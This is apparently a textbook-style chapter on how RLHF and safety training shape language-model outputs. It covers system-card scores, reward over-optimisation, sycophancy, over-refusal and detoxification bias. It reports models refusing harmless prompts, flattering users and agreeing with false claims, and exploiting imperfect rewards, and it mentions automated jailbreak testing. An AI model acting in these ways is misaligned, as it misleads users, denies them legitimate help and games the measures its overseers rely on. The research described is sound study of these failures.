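Truthfulness does not always fall. Ouyang and colleagues used the same questions, TruthfulQA, and found small improvements in all but the smallest InstructGPT model. The two groups trained on different data, and Ouyang and colleagues' models wrote their own answers while Li and colleagues' models chose from a list.

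Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier research found that size alone did not make models more trustworthy on these measures. But they used one dataset from 2022 and added no data aimed at toxicity, bias or privacy. Commercial developers add such data, so the study is better evidence about training on general-purpose preferences than about finished products.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

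Large developers release major models with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how they tested for them. OpenAI's cards include a score on difficult conversations involving content that its policies forbid, and an estimate of how often the model would produce such content in ordinary use.

The difficult conversations come from real use of OpenAI's products, and OpenAI chose ones that its existing models handled badly. It adopted them because recent models almost never failed an older, easier set. According to the GPT-5 system card, the conversations run over several turns and cover several languages, and a language model grades the answers against the relevant policy. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives the percentage of answers that did not break the policy. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models released in July.

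| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | 80.8 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 96.2 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Sexual content | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 |
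| Gore | 80.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 |

Scores improved most on hate and harassment. Most of the other scores go up and down from one model to the next, and OpenAI considers the GPT-5.6 models similar to their predecessors except on gore. The two smaller models did even worse on gore, at 60.0 and 58.5 percent.

The extremism and gore sets probably contain only 53 and 65 conversations, because every extremism score in the card is a multiple of 1/53 and every gore score is a multiple of 1/65. If so, Sol's lower score on gore means it failed six more conversations than GPT-5.5.

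In September, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of difficult conversation, with large gains in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intent.

A test built from prompts that defeated a developer's older models can exaggerate how much a new model has improved. The older models will score badly by design, and the new one may do better only because it fails on different prompts. OpenAI acknowledges this in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. An automated attacker wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores from those models were to be expected. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half of the prompts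 from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. This check is useful, but those prompts were also aimed at the older models.

### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

A user can't infer much about everyday risk from a score of 98 percent on the hardest conversations. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, Mowshowitz cares less about whether someone can trick a model into a hateful statement than about whether such statements are rare in practice. OpenAI's second kind of figure addresses that question.

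OpenAI tests a new model on a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, leaving out any that contain images or other media. It removes the last answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic grader then checks the replacements against each policy.

OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns would violate the harassment policy. Compared with GPT-5.5, forbidden sexual content rose from 50 to about 70 per 100,000 turns, and bad answers about mental health fell from about 30 to 20. No other category changed significantly. One of these two changes could be chance, because OpenAI tested many categories using a threshold at which roughly one comparison in ten would look significant even if nothing had changed.

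The company also checked the method by regenerating GPT-5.5's answers and comparing them with the answers users had received. The estimated rate was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for the rarest categories.

Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534 percent of that model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. That leaves about 47 violations in 100,000, more than five times the July figure. OpenAI substantially changed its method in between and warns against comparing estimates from before and after the change, so the difference does not establish a fivefold improvement.

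GPT-2's 48 percent on RealToxicityPrompts is also not comparable with either figure, because that test allowed 25 attempts per prompt and used a different classifier with a different definition of toxicity.

### How much of this is due to training?

OpenAI runs both kinds of test on the model without the product's filters, so filters cannot explain the figures. Users should therefore see fewer violations than the estimates suggest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the product includes classifiers that monitor the network's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other programs scan certain conversations and block unsafe output.

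Filters can also make up for a model that has got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) describes a new version of Sol for ChatGPT. On difficult prompts about sexual content, 91.4 percent of its answers complied with the policy, compared with 97.0 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it with an additional filter to stop graphic erotic text from reaching users, so a count of what users saw might have shown no decline.

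It is harder to say how much fine-tuning and human feedback contribute to the model's own behaviour. OpenAI removes some harmful text from the pretraining data and uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason about OpenAI's policies before they answer. For Astra, it changed both the mix of pretraining data and how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. The published tables can't separate these influences because they compare each model with earlier finished models instead of with its own base model.

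The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in May and June 2026. The model's score on difficult prompts about sexual content rose from 83.6 to 98.9 percent with the first update, then fell to 97.0 percent with the second. Its score on gore rose from 60.4 to 79.7 percent, then to 82.7 percent. The updates presumably left pretraining unchanged, in which case later training would be responsible for most of the change. However, OpenAI does not describe what it did, and the scores come from small sets of prompts.

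### What the tests miss

Toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of some dialects and some words for minority groups, so a model's score can improve even if it insults people as often as before. This may happen, for example, if training makes the model stop mentioning gay people. Outside researchers could measure such disparities in Perspective API but could not explain them, because Google controlled the classifier.

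The problem gets worse when developers use the same classifier in both training and evaluation. Some have used Perspective to filter training data or label examples, and then to grade the finished model. If the classifier wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect and the model learns to avoid it. The final test then gives the model a better score for avoiding the dialect, so it doesn't reveal the error.

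Measuring how often rare outputs occur requires very large tests. If a model passes all 53 conversations in a set, its true failure rate on such conversations could still be as high as 5.5 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). A tester would have to read about 35,000 turns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harassment violation at the rate OpenAI estimated for Sol.

At such low rates, the grader's mistakes also matter. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would report 10 violations in 100,000 turns from a model that never broke the rules, which is more than the 8.6 estimated for Sol. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour but still considers them useful for showing the direction of a change.

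Most of the older evidence is also in English. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's training data was English, and the model sometimes answered in English when the user wrote in another language. OpenAI's difficult conversations cover other languages, but the tables give only a single average score for each category, so readers can't tell whether a model does well in English but badly in Korean, for example.

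Evidence is also limited for long conversations. The toxicity tests measured continuations of a sentence or two. OpenAI's estimates for ordinary use include long conversations, but the new model writes only the last reply, and an older model wrote the earlier ones. If the new model tends to steer conversations toward unwanted outputs over twenty turns, this method will not detect it.

Another OpenAI test has a simulated user talk with the model about self-harm, mental health or emotional dependence and adapt to its answers. A grader checks every message the model writes. On self-harm, 90.1 percent of the August Sol's messages complied with the policy, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. Because the score counts messages, a 90 percent result could mean that one conversation in ten contained only bad answers or that every ten-message conversation contained one. The simulated users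 are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the new model with real users. When it released the model, OpenAI had not yet explained why the two results differed.

### Measuring toxicity after Perspective API

Much of the published research on toxicity depends on Perspective API, which will close at the end of December. Google stopped handling requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

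While Perspective was running, Google retrained it without telling users, which changed researchers' results. Two studies that report the same toxicity score a few years apart may therefore have measured slightly different things.

No single tool has replaced Perspective. Some researchers use classifiers such as Detoxify, which they can download and keep unchanged, but its scores are not interchangeable with Perspective's. OpenAI uses a language model to grade answers against a written policy, a method that can account for context and cover harms that don't involve rude words. However, the developer controls the policy, the test conversations and the grader, and OpenAI revises all three over time. In the July card, for example, OpenAI merged its separate scores for hate and harassment into one, and it advises against comparing the new scores with those in earlier cards.

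Researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so others can still study how the classifier behaved or check a replacement against it. But from January, nobody will be able to score a new model's output with Perspective and compare the result directly with GPT-2's.

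## How can a reward make unwanted words more common?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever earned them the score. If a reward is slightly biased towards a word nobody asked for, training makes the model use that word more often, which is how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins", mostly in metaphors, and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, though nobody was especially alarmed.

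Mentions of "goblin" became noticeably more common with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the system prompt for one option, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

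A playful prompt could explain some of that without any fault in training. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

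OpenAI did not publish how much higher, but the difference need not have been large. With a KL penalty whose strength $\beta$ is 0.1, a bonus of just 0.1 for mentioning a goblin would multiply the odds of such an answer by $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or 2.7, at the best possible policy. (These numbers are invented.)

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also became more common in answers without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The model uses the same row of weights for a word in every context, so training can raise the word's logit by a similar amount with and without the prompt. For a rare word, this means a similar proportional rise in probability. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and changes in earlier layers could have the same effect.

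Reusing a model's answers as training data made the problem worse. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, so the next round of fine-tuning taught the model to write goblins directly, and it then wrote more of them for later rounds to reuse. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

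OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 dropped. For future training, it removed the faulty reward and filtered out examples containing the creature words. Both remedies came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of a list of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction. In April it reported no figures for a model trained with the corrected reward and the filtered data, so there is no public measurement of their effect.

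Other verbal habits remain unexplained. In August 2026, users noticed ChatGPT swearing more often. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* reports that the swearing began at roughly the time OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5, and mentions a recipe with an expletive in the quantity of sliced green onions. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has traced the swearing to a reward. TechRadar's reporter had already typed "God damn" in that chat, so the model may have been matching the user's tone.

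### Why more training can make answers worse

OpenAI wanted nerdy, playful answers and trained on a score that measured this only roughly. Every reward model is a rough measure too, because it predicts people's judgements imperfectly. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In RLHF, this leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while people would judge the answers to be getting better for a while and then worse.

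An over-optimised model can get high scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what people want. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. His examples of over-optimisation from early chatbots include stock openings such as "Certainly!", constant apologies, and an answer that repeated the word "Javascript" over and over.

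Researchers can't easily ask people to judge a model at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the reward model from InstructGPT, with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained much smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy against one proxy at a time, with no KL penalty, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

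The gold reward followed a simple curve:

$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. A reward of zero is the model's average before reinforcement learning. With invented values of 1 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20, falls by a quarter by 64, and returns to zero at about 148. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning, although its proxy reward is still rising.

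Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the decline came later and was gentler. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The researchers saw the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula, in best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't train the language model, so the problem comes from selecting hard on an imperfect score, not from reinforcement learning itself.

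Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing high-scoring answers would partly mean choosing answers whose noise happens to be high. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has some other distribution or something else is going wrong. One possibility is that training leads the policy to write answers unlike any the reward model has seen.

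Later work found the same curve in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that Gao and colleagues' formula fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The most recent version of the law brings in the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain, which is roughly proportional to

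$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer who allows too little divergence wastes data, and one who allows too much risks exploiting the proxy's errors. In experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 11 percent.

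### Why comparisons reward agreement

Sycophancy is the best-studied error of this kind. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from three companies and found sycophancy in all of them. When users replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

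To see whether human judgements were responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data using 23 features, such as how assertive or truthful each answer was. They fitted a model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being chosen. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

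They also wrote answers to users who had stated a misconception. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, and it is difficult for people to penalise false answers they don't recognise as false.

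A larger study at Meta suggests the preference for agreement is weaker than this implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were, and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Source of the comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
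|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

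A weak preference can still matter, because training amplifies it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), this happens when, among the answers the model already writes, those that agree with the user get higher rewards than those that correct the user. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30 percent of the time and agreement earns an extra reward of 0.5. At a $\beta$ of 0.25, the best policy agrees 76 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. With best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with $n$ on those questions and decreased on the others. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced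 others.

Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expected that harmless-sounding values such as empathy and social harmony would make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against grading guidelines that emphasised these values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with guidelines that suppressed them. Giving a model a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, averaging 7 points across 14 models. Some sycophancy therefore comes from the conversation rather than the reward.

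### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Lambert quotes an exchange in which it replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

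OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 above a flattering one, and the user-feedback reward scores the flattering one 0.5 above the honest one. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the feedback reward 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.13. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, although neither reward has changed.

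OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the error, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new reward.

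The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This account is OpenAI's early assessment, and it does not include an experiment that retrained the model without the feedback reward.

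### Defences and the evidence for them

The most direct defence is to collect fresh comparisons, so that the reward model is trained on the kinds of answer the policy now produces. More data reduced over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The slow growth in Aouad and colleagues' formula is discouraging, but they drew all their comparisons from the starting model's answers, so they did not test whether comparisons of the latest policy's answers would help more.

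New comparisons won't help if they contain the old bias. Developers often check labels by measuring how much labelers agree, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias all the labelers in the same direction, so that they agree on wrong labels. Changing who labels the answers may help more. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who label answers to their own questions are especially likely to reward answers that agree with them, because they share the misconception in the question. They have not tested this. The contrast between Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment is consistent with it, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

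A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. Suppose that four of them give an answer a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The average, 1.4, still looks good. Coste and colleagues instead tried using the lowest reward, which is −1 here, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, which gives 0.68 if the multiple is 0.5.

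Both methods stopped over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. They reduced it in PPO training, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times larger, and the policy improved much less. Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results from one network with three separate output layers.

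These experiments simulated human error by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. Random errors affect each reward model a little differently, so disagreement between the models reveals them. Using several reward models therefore protects well against accidents of training, but poorly against a bias in the data. If most labelers prefer flattery, all five models will learn to reward it, so they won't disagree.

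The KL penalty is the main defence in practice, according to Lambert. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early, keeping the policy closer to its starting point but making it no better than an unpenalised policy at the same distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is also poorly suited to controlling a single word. Raising the probability of "goblin" at some point in a sentence from 0.0001 to 0.000275, an increase of 175 percent, adds only about 0.0001 to the KL divergence there, so a developer who monitors the total will not notice. A stronger penalty would limit the increase in "goblin", but it would equally limit everything else the policy learns from the reward.

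If developers know what the error is, they can correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from answers that agree with a false claim, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, this penalty is 0.5, the same as the extra reward for agreeing, and the model goes back to agreeing 30 percent of the time. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method needs a program that can reliably detect agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes too. In a simpler approach, Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation before the reward model scored it, and best-of-n sampling then chose fewer sycophantic answers.

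Finally, developers can count words. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, describes removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from training data as a routine part of shaping a model's personality. OpenAI's investigation is the best public evidence that counting words can help find a cause, because it connected a habit in ChatGPT's answers with one reward. But the count included goblins only because someone had happened to notice them, and the company had the 175 percent figure for months before it looked for the source. Comparing every word's frequency between one version of a model and the next would not depend on someone noticing a word first, though people would still have to separate unwanted habits from legitimate uses.

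Counting words is much less useful for detecting sycophancy, because "you're right" is a good answer when the user is right. An audit has to check the user's claim as well as the reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader checks both, and it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92 percent of 299 examples.

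## What wanted output is lost along with the unwanted?

After safety training, a model may refuse harmless questions, handle some dialects worse, score lower on tests of general ability, or give everyone much the same answer.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

A model trained to refuse a harmful request can also refuse a harmless one that the network processes similarly, as with the question about killing a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* contrasts a harmless prompt, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?", with a toxic one about "terminating people I don't like".

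The paper's experiments fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that resembled them rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10 percent partway through training. The similarity between toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes, measured by the $K$ in Ren and Sutherland's formula, stayed high throughout, so ordinary fine-tuning did not separate them.

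Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how many prompts a model refuses from a set that sound alarming but are safe. The test set XSTest has 250 such prompts, which experts wrote by hand and matched with unsafe prompts of similar structure. OR-Bench has 1,319 difficult ones, which one language model generated from toxic words and several other models checked. Automatic generation gives a larger test, but it relies on models to classify prompts as harmless.

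A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on over-refusal, so the rate means little without a second figure for harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both for 21 models with downloadable weights. These are five of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
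| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a high refusal rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

These five models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some newer models still refuse many prompts on sensitive subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of 60 trials on prompts classed as benign. There were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, in a field where developers are deliberately cautious, so the result is weak evidence about refusals in everyday use. Refusal rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. Amazon's Nova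 Pro refused 0.6 percent of the whole set under the standard framing and 86.7 percent under another.

### Teaching a model to tell the two apart

The obvious way to keep a model from refusing harmless prompts that resemble toxic ones is to add such prompts, with helpful answers, to the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* compares this with contrastive training, an extra stage before ordinary safety fine-tuning. This stage uses the hidden states that 250 harmless lookalikes and 500 toxic prompts produce in a middle layer. It adjusts the weights up to that layer to pull prompts of the same kind together and push the two kinds apart, pushing hardest on the pairs that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen. When the model is then fine-tuned for safety, a refusal learned on a toxic prompt should spread less to its lookalikes.

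| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | PHTest prompts answered | Safe on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | With lookalikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive stage first | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | With lookalikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive stage first | 85% | 90% | 91% |

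PHTest is another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Neither set was used for training, so memorisation doesn't explain the gains. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted an evasive answer without those phrases as a proper one.

### Giving the safe part of an answer

Better separation doesn't help when the same question could come from a student or a bomb-maker. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse. They asked it twice for the same technical figures for igniting a firework composition from a distance. It supplied them when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the request began "Tell me how to light". Its decision depended on the wording, although the information was equally dangerous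 both times.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward so that it depends on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. One model scores how well the answer complies with the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. Using invented scores, step-by-step instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a general overview of known methods 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. A safety score of zero cancels any amount of helpfulness. Mu and colleagues described a rule-based method that adds the scores instead, so a sufficiently helpful answer can outweigh a safety penalty. When the scores are multiplied, an answer can also earn helpfulness points indirectly, by explaining a refusal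 or suggesting a safe alternative.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with the new approach. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent.

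The automatic grader found only small gains in helpfulness on harmless prompts. The largest gain, more than a point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts, where the old model simply refused and the new one added warnings or alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method makes refusals more useful, but weaker evidence that it prevents needless ones. The new model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour slightly more often, although its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful than the old model's.

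Other researchers have since taken a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's activations so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative, without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Speech by and about minorities

Two 2021 studies examined how the biases of toxicity classifiers affect a language model when developers use the classifiers, or their training data, to make the model less toxic. Neither used human feedback the way InstructGPT did.

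*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to GPT-2, including fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. The researchers tested the resulting models on harmless tweets in African-American English, the same tweets rewritten in the English associated with white Americans, and harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With a method that steers the hidden states, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the rewritten tweets and 4.3 on those mentioning minorities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on the rewritten tweets. With another method at full strength, it was nearly 400 times as high.

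People who compared the models' writing saw the same pattern, with all the detoxified models more likely to change the subject after a prompt in African-American English. Xu and colleagues trace this to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and many genuinely toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with toxicity. A language model trained to avoid toxicity then also avoids the dialect and the names.

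In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues retrained a model with 1.4 billion weights on web text from which they had removed documents with high toxicity scores. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, especially text about women, and worsened its predictions of African-American English more than those of white-aligned English. Human raters confirmed that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but they also found that, after strong detoxification, most of the text the toxicity classifier still scored above 0.75 was not toxic. In the most heavily filtered model's output, 30 percent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

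Recent studies still find unequal treatment, most clearly for identity terms. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those mentioning Latinos, compared with 8.6 percent of all harmless prompts in the test. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. Needless refusals about some groups can also coexist with poor protection for others. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model.

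The evidence on dialect is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used automatic rules to translate a standard test of reward models into African American Language, another name for the dialect. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in the original version, but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher in the translation. The dialect can therefore weaken safety as well as helpfulness. On texts that people had written, however, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the dialect versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the automatic translation.

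*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found preferences in both directions. Ten reward models tended to favour the standard version of programming problems and the dialect version of logic and planning problems, though the differences were all small. Nine base models all predicted the dialect less well than matching standard text before any post-training, so suppression can't be the only cause of the gap in finished models. Yang didn't train models to measure how much each stage adds to that gap.

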